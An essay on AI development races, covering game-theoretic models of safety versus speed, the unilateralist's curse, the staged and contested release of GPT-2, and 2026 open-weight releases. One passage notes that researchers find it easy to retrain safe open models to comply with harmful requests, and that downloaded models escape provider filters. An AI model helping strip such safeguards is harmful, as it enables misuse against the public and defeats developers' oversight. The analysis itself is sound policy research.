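Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between their scores and on a number called decisiveness. A state that is 0.3 ahead after subtracting its precautions wins 95% of the time if decisiveness is 10, but only 57% of the time if it is 1. When luck matters more, skipping precautions improves a state's chance of winning by less, so both states are usually more careful.

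When decisiveness is extremely high, their model gives the same rule as before: the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks, and two states that learn they are close can't gain much by cutting safety.

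Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. It is probably fairly high for frontier AI, since developers mostly build on earlier models and have a fair idea of what they will gain from more computing power. If so, publishing capabilities could make a close race worse.

The Cold War illustrates how knowing a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", without showing the missiles. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An accurate count might have prevented much of that build-up. With satellites, seeing Soviet progress made the United States speed up. President Eisenhower had given the American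 satellite programme low priority, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view in October 1957, the United States hurried and launched its own satellite within four months.

These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it. The cases also show governments spending more and moving faster, which isn't quite the same as giving up safety.

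The advice to keep capabilities secret can be reconciled with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes pacing harder. In a race with a single round, a team can use information about its rivals only to decide how many precautions to drop, but in repeated dealings, each side can use it to notice a breach and respond. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when the parties already have an agreement to monitor, and riskiest when they have none. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

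### Accidents by losers, shared losses and the price of safety

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a company running second can also cause one, by testing or releasing a dangerous model before anyone has clearly won. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well. This makes both states less careful, because each now controls only part of the risk and so gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and both states' precautions matter equally, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would have chosen maximum safety in that case.

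They also find that a government that cares a lot about avoiding disaster still cuts its precautions when it faces a rival that cares less, since otherwise it would be more likely to lose.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race even though a disaster would deprive every one of them of everything it could have won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. Critics sometimes suppose that such models produce a race only because developers don't suffer from their own accidents, but that is wrong about this one. The model does leave out everyone else's losses, unless the teams happen to care about them.

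*To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption, that a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. A careful company is then not harmed by a rival's accident, and may even benefit from it. This assumption fits an accident that ruins one company's product better than it fits a global catastrophe.

Another assumption is that each precaution slows a developer down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) varies how much safety reduces performance. If it does so only slightly, developers stay careful even when they are almost level. If the reduction is large, closing the gap between them sets off a race to the bottom, so a subsidy that helps a struggling company catch up can make everyone less safe. Safety can even help a developer in the market. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may discover that a company ignored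 precautions and refuse to buy its product, leaving the company with no earnings from it. That threat offers little protection against a model that behaves well until its first serious failure, because customers can't see the fault in time.

Speed may also make safety work less effective. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI systems at each level of capability could help with safety research, but racing gives them less time to do so before the next level arrives. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety and towards capabilities. If this is right, a company in a race would have to put more effort into safety just to stay as safe as before.

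### Leaders, followers and ways out

In the original model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer when capabilities are public. This may favour helping the most careful developer get far ahead, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a reason to hesitate. It examines when states use a risky technology before learning how to reduce its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one waits until it has caught up. Between bitter rivals, however, a wider gap increases the danger, according to the summary of this work by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A state that expects to lose anyway, and hates losing, risks little more by using the technology early.

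In *The IAEA Solution*, Trager and Stafford also examine a bargain that might stop the gamble. The weaker side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain has no outside enforcer and lasts only as long as both sides benefit from it. When being ahead is very valuable, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

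Companies may have more options than these models give them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) agreed that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but treated this as a collective action problem that the companies could work to solve. All three worked with OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), lists four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, collaborating on technical work, becoming more transparent, and giving companies incentives to meet standards.

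Two of these fit clearly into the model. Joint technical work can reduce enmity, because a company that shares in a rival's success loses less when the rival wins. A common standard can help even more. In the earlier race with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety was only 0.3. If an inspector kept both teams' safety at 0.6 or higher, the follower could overtake only if the leader's safety were above 0.9. The leader could therefore choose 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 10%. With a minimum of 0.7, the leader could take every precaution.

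So a minimum standard can produce a large improvement without requiring perfect safety, because it rules out the follower's most reckless options and the leader no longer has to guard against them. The calculation assumes that somebody can measure safety and enforce the minimum on both teams. An unenforced standard would change nothing because, like a promise in a prisoner's dilemma, it would leave the incentives as they were.

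### What players do in simulated races

The models assume that players calculate perfectly. To learn how people actually behave, researchers have had them compete in artificial races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe round advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe round by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize, which the two share if they tie. Each unsafe choice makes a company more likely to suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it earned but doesn't affect its rival.

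*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the incentives in such a race. The table gives each company's expected earnings if it makes the same choice in every round, where *p* is the probability that a company loses everything if it is always unsafe.

| Your company | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
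| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is below about 51%, a company can expect more points by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, and if *p* is above about 92%, it can expect more by being safe. In between, each company does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt. When *p* is 70%, for example, two safe companies can expect 59 points each and two unsafe ones about 20. But if only one of the unsafe companies switches to safety, it can expect 5.4, so they can both stay unsafe and face a 70% chance of ruin that neither wants.

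In the experiment, falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. This supports the models in which weaker teams take larger risks. It also suggests that a race can become more dangerous as it goes on, even if everyone starts out careful, because someone usually falls behind. The setback affects only the player who took the risk, so we can't learn from the experiment how people would treat a danger to everyone.

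*Humans Are More Diverse* compares human players with frontier language models in this kind of race. The people played in more varied ways, while the models tended towards extreme policies. Researchers who substitute AI models for human subjects could therefore get a misleading picture of how a real race would go.

Intelligence Rising is a much freer exercise, in which people act out possible futures of AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. The facilitators noticed that races destabilised the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. They also found that it was hard to align the interests of companies with those of states, a conflict that a two-player model leaves out.

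These observations are mainly useful for showing which problems recur when people with different goals have to respond to one another. They are the impressions of the people running the games, who also help shape what happens in them. Players suffer no real harm from a catastrophe in a role-playing exercise, and some may find a race more interesting to play than a long period of restraint. The share of games that end badly is therefore not a reliable forecast.

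### Whether AI is an arms race at all

This reasoning assumes that winning the race is worth a great deal, which Katja Grace disputes in the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI. The essay compares three simple games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 point for building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. In the second, which Grace calls the "suicide race", anyone who builds destroys everyone, and each player loses 10 points. In the third, the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everyone and otherwise works as it does in the arms race.

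| Game | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 each | Builder 9, other −10 | −1 each |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 each | Builder −1, other −10 | −6 each |
| Suicide race | 0 each | Builder −11, other −10 | −11 each |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, and the safety-or-suicide race is a stag hunt. In the suicide race, nobody has a reason to build. With the payoffs Grace invented, the players are in a stag hunt if the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Building is always the better choice below that range and always the worse one above it.

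Even in the stag hunt, if the chance of destruction is 50%, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Grace's argument shows that people who believe the danger is high can't justify racing merely by pointing out that a rival exists, but it doesn't show that rivals will stop, because they may not be that sure of each other.

Grace also gives an example in which a player should hold back even though the rival is racing at full speed. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the rival wins with a safe AI, there is a 5% chance that it wastes the opportunity. Putting everything into safety reduces the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of the player's safety work also benefits the rival.

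Racing is the worse choice here, though it seems the obvious one. Your safety work roughly halves the 14% chance of a bad outcome, a gain of 7 percentage points, while you lose about half of 5%, or 2.5 points, by making the rival's victory certain. But racing would be better if the rival used less than about a fifth of your work. Grace's friends objected that the other side might indeed ignore the research. They added that a rival's values might be worse, so even a small chance of surviving could make it worth fighting over who is in charge.

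In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone clumsier might sprint first. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares it to several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that the rush to build AI does not prove that rushing is in the interest of those doing it. This matters because developers use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on other people and to dismiss attempts at coordination.

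Readers of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that soldiers hidden in one competitor's horse would attack the other competitors too. One suggested that the analogy should put all the competitors in the same city, pulling horses into different districts. If a competitor builds an unsafe AI, everybody loses whether or not they raced, and if the AI is safe, everyone else is at the winner's mercy. Another reader concluded that the only rational choices are to compete as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole race.

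The reader's objection to the image is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. Playing harder can raise the chance that the horse contains soldiers, and safety work can make a rival's horse less dangerous. The reader also treats a rival's safe victory as a total loss, which in effect assumes full enmity. Someone who would be reasonably content to see the rival succeed has a much weaker reason to race. The other choice the reader allows, stopping the whole game, is close to what Grace recommends.

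*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more mathematical reply. If a catastrophe would hit everyone equally and the rival will race anyway, the expected loss from it appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out. In Grace's third game, a player facing a rival that builds loses an expected 5 points to the 50% chance of destruction, whether it builds too or holds back. The player then weighs the 1 point it loses by building against an expected loss of 5 points to a victorious rival, so it builds.

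An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this logic to states. It predicts that they will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they see guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse.

This argument explains well why a race is hard to leave once it has started, but it doesn't show that a race has to start, because the cancellation depends on the rival racing whatever happens. It also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. A rival's victory can hurt only those who survive, so beating the rival is worth less as the risk grows. In Grace's game, a player facing a 95% chance of destruction would lose only half a point on average to a victorious rival, which is less than the player would give up by building. A state would still race only if it thought defeat worse than catastrophe, which means enmity above 1.

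A reader of Grace's newsletter distinguished an arms race, in which being stronger than the other side matters throughout, from a race with a finish line. The reader thought AI was closer to an arms race unless recursive self-improvement turns out to be very powerful. Armstrong and colleagues model a race with a finish line. Without a finish line, a developer loses less by coming second and has less reason to take extreme risks for a small lead, though it may be under pressure for longer.

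Grace's essay in Time also gives a reason why developers might race even if the argument about thin ice is correct. Most people don't much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. They would get most of the reward for winning and bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so racing can be in their interest even when it is terrible for everyone else.

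## Why one optimist among many well-meaning parties is enough

AI developers could pass a safe limit even if each of them cared only about the common good and didn't mind who got ahead. They would still have to judge whether the next step is safe, and their judgements would differ. If any of them could take the step alone, the most optimistic one would decide for everybody.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their imaginary cases, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide not to, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the whole world cools by almost one degree.

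In the middle of the nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, even though everyone else had left rabbits alone.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

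In the mathematical model of the curse, an action has a true value, *V*, which is positive if the action does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. Each of the *N* parties has only an estimate of *V*, equal to *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

If the action is harmful, each party has some probability *p* of making an error large enough for the action to look good. It holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *N* parties hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

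probability that someone goes ahead = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *p* is 5%, so each party judges correctly 95% of the time. With ten parties, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty parties, it is about 92%.

The value of *p* depends on how harmful the action is compared with the size of the parties' errors in judging it. Bostrom and colleagues use errors that follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them between −1 and 1. An action worth −2 then looks good to only 2% of parties, and someone in a group of five takes it 11% of the time. For an action worth −1, those figures rise to 16% and 58%. If estimates of an AI model's danger vary enormously, even a catastrophic release can look good to somebody.

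Five parties miss a good action worth +1 only if all five underrate it enough to reject it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Extra parties therefore add very little chance of benefit and a lot of risk.

The unilateralist's curse also affects developers who are guessing where the safe limit lies. Suppose the true limit is 100 on some scale of capability, and the guesses follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. If every developer goes as far as its own guess allows, the highest guess determines how far AI development goes. The highest guess averages about 112 with five developers and 122 with fifty, even though the guesses are right on average.

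Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When many bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much. Both curses can arise even when estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. An optimistic bias makes the problem worse. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that if most people overrate an action, even a single party may wrongly go ahead. Companies that want profit as well as the common good have a further reason to act, so they are more likely to go ahead than the formula implies.

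### Shared errors and repeated chances

The figures of 40% and 92% hold only if the parties' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and run similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of them goes ahead. The table shows how much lower this chance is when each party has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. In the middle column, half the variation in errors comes from a source all the parties share (a correlation of 0.5).

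| Parties | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 47% | 5% |

Fifty parties with half-shared errors are about as dangerous as twelve independent ones. AI developers probably belong somewhere in the middle column, so counting them overstates the problem. But when a group with shared errors is wrong, most of its members are wrong at once, which leaves few to warn the others.

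Repeated decisions push the risk back up, because a developer that holds back today can reconsider next month but can't take back a model once it is published. If five developers consider the same harmful release on four occasions, with independent errors each time, they have twenty chances to go wrong, and the probability of at least one release rises from 23% for a single occasion to 64%. The true increase would be smaller, because people who were cautious last month usually have the same reasons to be cautious this month.

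### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. A party that acts for the common good, and knows that others could take the same action, should become less willing to act alone. It should be just cautious enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. They suggest three ways to do this.

If the parties pool their data and reasoning, their estimates should move closer together and become more accurate. But talking takes time, and the parties may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, and sharing it widely would be the act in dispute. Even people who have seen the same facts often disagree.

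Each party can also adjust its own judgement without talking to anyone. A party's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if nobody else would have done so, so each party should estimate the action's value on the assumption that all the others have considered it and declined. In auctions, sensible bidders protect themselves in the same way, by bidding less than they think the item is worth.

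Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious the parties should be when the true values of possible actions follow the same bell curve as the errors. A lone party should go ahead on any positive estimate. Two parties should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for one above 1. With four parties, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but an action worth +1 then goes ahead 94% of the time instead of almost always.

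Raising the standard for acting works well only if the other parties do it too. If just one of the four raises its standard, the chance of the harmful action falls only from 50% to 42%. The party also has to know roughly how many others there are and how independent their errors are, and the value of a real decision is seldom a single number. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the calculation will usually be too hard for people. Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree doesn't help much either, because it assumes they start from identical beliefs.

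The third way is to follow a group rule, even while privately disagreeing with the result. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one party or to the whole group will do. If only the tallest person may decide, the chance of the harmful action in the 5% example drops to 5%, whatever the group's size. A majority vote among five independent voters goes wrong only about 0.1% of the time, but this rises to 5% if the voters all make the same errors.

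The parties are unlikely to accept an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, so the serious candidates are existing laws and customs, or a vote. But national laws generally apply only within a country's borders. If every developer obeys its own government, the unilateralist's curse reappears among the governments, and the most permissive one decides for all of them.

Parties that settle the matter by vote must decide who takes part. A vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who gave up that ability because they thought the action wrong. In AI, this would exclude people who, for safety reasons, refused to build frontier models, as well as the public, who would bear most of the risk. A party might also want a vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding such a party, because it would influence the others without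 giving up any freedom of its own.

If a real vote is impossible, each party can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority to agree. People often overestimate how many others share their opinions, but even a rough guess helps if the optimists realize they are unusually optimistic.

### How much society already does

Armstrong (2016), who also helped build the 2013 race model, accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but doubts that it matters everywhere. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet against everyone else's wishes. Governments have long experience of negotiating such matters, and negotiators share information and estimates as they go.

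Other institutions make use of over-optimism. Armstrong imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because the later stages of testing exist largely to find such dangers. This holds even though many others are running similar searches, so that the curse seems to be a reason for caution. Similarly, a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

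Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection. Protection can be missing because a disaster is so rare that nobody has prepared for it, because regulation is weak, or because a technology is too new for regulators to have caught up. Armstrong's example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, which governments in the 1920s could not control. Armstrong thinks that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, will have all three problems.

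A false positive in a drug search wastes some laboratory time, since somebody can still stop the drug. A developer can likewise restrict or withdraw an AI model that runs only on the developer's own computers, but nobody can stop a model once people have downloaded it.

### Mavericks who were right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already hold people back, so a principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. Its examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons, the essay says that the dangers are well known and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor.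 It concludes that people who want to stop something should point to a specific harm instead of appealing to a general rule.

Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this in their 2013 version, where they say the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for their argument. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. Earlier societies may also have had a bias toward deference that the curse corrected, though that bias may since have faded in science, where people win prizes for being first. Or humanity may have been lucky, having in effect made one large bet on science that paid off.

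The last reply is stronger than it sounds. A long run of successes is good evidence for a policy only if the successes were at least partly independent. If they all depended on new knowledge being mostly harmless, they would be weak evidence about a technology for which that might be false. One reader of the LessWrong essay similarly argued that acting alone could be good until it suddenly isn't. Another replied that people in every age could have said this about their own time.

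The historical examples also fit the model poorly, because it assumes that everyone wants the common good and disagrees only about how to achieve it. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share that aim. A reader noted that the same is true of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them were involved in what the papers exposed. The mavericks' record is therefore a good reason not to defer to people with other aims, but a weaker reason to ignore colleagues who share the same aims and have seen the same evidence.

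Deference can also protect those in power. In Ellsberg's case, a vote among people with access to the papers would presumably have kept them secret, although many in the public would have wanted to see them. The 2013 version compares this with a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can break it up by leaving. If they all learned to defer to one another, the cartel would last longer and everyone else would be worse off. A few AI companies that agreed to defer to one another might protect the public from a reckless release, but they might also protect themselves from competition. Giving outsiders a say would reduce this danger, but outsiders may lack the technical information they need to judge a release.

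One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise. Groups need members who form independent opinions, since a vote among people who copy each other is no better than one person's guess. But a group can encourage independent opinions without letting each member act on them alone.

### When any one party can block a good action

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics of the curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block a good action. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays. If ten states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing. Their real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of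 five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve the national interest, but in 2011 the United States defended one by saying that the resolution would impede peace talks.

A rule meant to stop reckless action can easily create this second problem. If any one of ten reviewers at a company can stop the release of an AI model, a good release will fail as often as the treaty. Giving each reviewer a veto may still be sensible when a wrong release would do far more damage than a wrong delay. It is harder to defend when both mistakes would do about the same damage, and a majority vote would then usually be better.

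For a pause in AI development, the two problems are the same, because any frontier developer can spoil the pause by going ahead, as the curse predicts. A developer that underrates the danger of AI will also underrate the value of pausing. Requiring unanimous consent to continue would protect the pause from a single optimist, but if unanimous consent were needed before anyone had to stop, that optimist could block the pause.

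### GPT-2: one model, several decisions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. That August, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought withholding the full model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

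Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was one of the first people to try to reproduce the model. Leahy spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, using free computing power from Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June 2019, Leahy promised to publish the result on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade Leahy to hold back his copy of OpenAI's model, but a later talk with Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at another organisation, did. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Leahy still believed most of his original case for publishing but held back anyway, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues mean by complying in action and defying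 in thought. He gave up little by doing so, because the copy turned out weaker than even the small version OpenAI had already published, and he called the decision mostly symbolic.

OpenAI meanwhile published larger versions in stages, in May and August, and gave the full model to a few research partners. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and no one had yet published a model of the full size. Two other teams, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted a similar staged approach. OpenAI concluded that "Coordination is difficult, but possible". It found talking to other groups awkward because it meant discussing unpublished work candidly and often nobody knew whom to contact.

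Soon afterwards, a group at Brown University published a full-size copy. Two master's students with no experience of language models had done much of what OpenAI's strategy assumed to be hard, using computing that would have cost about $50,000 to rent. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that they published the model because many others could replicate it anyway and because such models were the best tools for detecting text that similar models had written.

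The first reason, that somebody else will publish the model anyway, is weaker than it looks, because the benefits of publication would then arrive anyway along with the harm. This makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make a bad release good. The two reasons are stronger together, because if criminals can build the model in private while defenders depend on a public copy, publishing it helps the defenders more than the criminals.

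OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. By then others had released larger models. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. The Brown group may therefore have judged the danger better than OpenAI did. The GPT-2 case is good evidence that one group can undo the restraint of several others, but not that the result was harmful.

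The number of people who could make the same choice kept growing. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. At that price, *N* in the formula is practically unlimited, and the only question is how long restraint lasts. A delay still helps if people use it to build defences. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, compared forecasts of AI risk to bets on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

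### Open-weight releases in 2026

The dispute over GPT-2 continues with far more capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Businesses are strongly interested in these models, as the title of Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026) suggests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese developers have embraced them.

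In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Late in September, more than a month after the release, Anthropic published a report arguing that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on the debate, explains that the timing matters because nobody can revoke access to a model once it has been downloaded. Anthropic can screen requests to its own closed models and shut down accounts, but a downloaded model has no such filters. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

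A company's decision to hold back a model binds only that company. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Scraps Release Of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so another developer may soon face the same choice and decide differently.

Commercial interests also play a part in these disagreements. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Amodei, who wants more caution, runs a company that sells access to closed models. But both sides also have public-spirited arguments. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power. A vote among the leading closed developers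 would give the decision to the firms whose power worries people like Seger, so a fair group rule would have to include others.

Staged release requires less of the parties because none has to defer to another. A developer first offers the model through its own website, watches how people use it, and publishes the parameters only if the results are reassuring. This can make its estimate of the danger more accurate. In the model of the curse, if everyone's errors were half as large, the chance that at least one of five parties wrongly takes an action worth −1 would fall from 58% to 11%. The method depends on keeping the parameters secret in the meantime. Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the parameters leaked after 12 days.

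## Why researchers continue despite their own fears

Some researchers keep building AI even though they think its danger is large. The unilateralist's curse does not explain their choice, because it works through people who underrate a danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, who did not resign, added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

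Whether these researchers could hold back together depends on why they continue. Those who continue only because their rivals do would stop if the rivals stopped, but those who find the work fascinating would keep going.

### The appeal of discovery

In 2015, after giving the keynote talk at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London, Hinton spoke with Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) records their conversation. Hinton, who then worked for Google, did not expect AI before 2070 and had little hope that it would do good, because "political systems will use it to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was doing the research in that case. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

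Hinton had just expressed a fear of political misuse at least 55 years away. When Khatchadourian asked a little later whether people could control an AI, Hinton doubted it, since less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But a danger half a century off is easy to set aside, so the remark is good evidence that curiosity can outweigh a distant worry but much weaker evidence that it would outweigh an immediate one.

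Khatchadourian heard in it an echo of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. In April 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. The transcript, which Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, shows that he was talking about the hydrogen bomb and then extended the remark to the atomic bomb.

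In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientific advisers who all hoped that the United States could avoid developing the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort would probably succeed, but he testified that they objected because they did not like the weapon. By early 1951 the weapon had a new design, which American Heritage's *A final interview with the most controversial father of the atomic age* traces to an insight by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Oppenheimer could not imagine the committee writing its 1949 report if it had known then what it knew by 1951. In its later reports, the committee discussed how to proceed with the work and never returned to the moral and political questions.

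People remember Oppenheimer's testimony as a confession of curiosity, and it does look like curiosity overcoming conscience, because a better design does not make a hydrogen bomb any less terrible. But in the same testimony he gave a second reason, the belief that somebody else would build the weapon anyway. He thought that with the technical knowledge he had by 1954, the advisers would have concluded that it was "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and would have recommended going ahead at full speed. If a design is elegant and practical, a rival can probably find it too.

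Edward Teller, whom Oppenheimer called the principal inventor of the hydrogen bomb, objected to Oppenheimer's use of the Bhagavad-Gita line about becoming death, "the destroyer of worlds". In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Teller called it an example of "the conceit of scientists", who imagine that they create something new when they only find what is already there. On this view, a scientist who holds back leaves the discovery to someone else. This argument is more convincing for physics than for engineering. Nuclear fission was there to be found, but a bomb or a frontier AI model exists only if thousands of people agree to build it.

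### Los Alamos after the German threat had gone

Los Alamos comes close to a natural test of scientists' motives, because many who worked there lost their main reason for the work before they finished it. They had joined because they feared Nazi Germany would build the bomb first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who arrived in January 1944, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, that this was his only reason. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up their own project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the Nuclear Museum, no other scientist left on moral grounds.

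Oppenheimer testified that the scientists never worked harder to speed up work on the atomic bomb than after Germany surrendered, because they were frantic to have it ready before the war with Japan ended.

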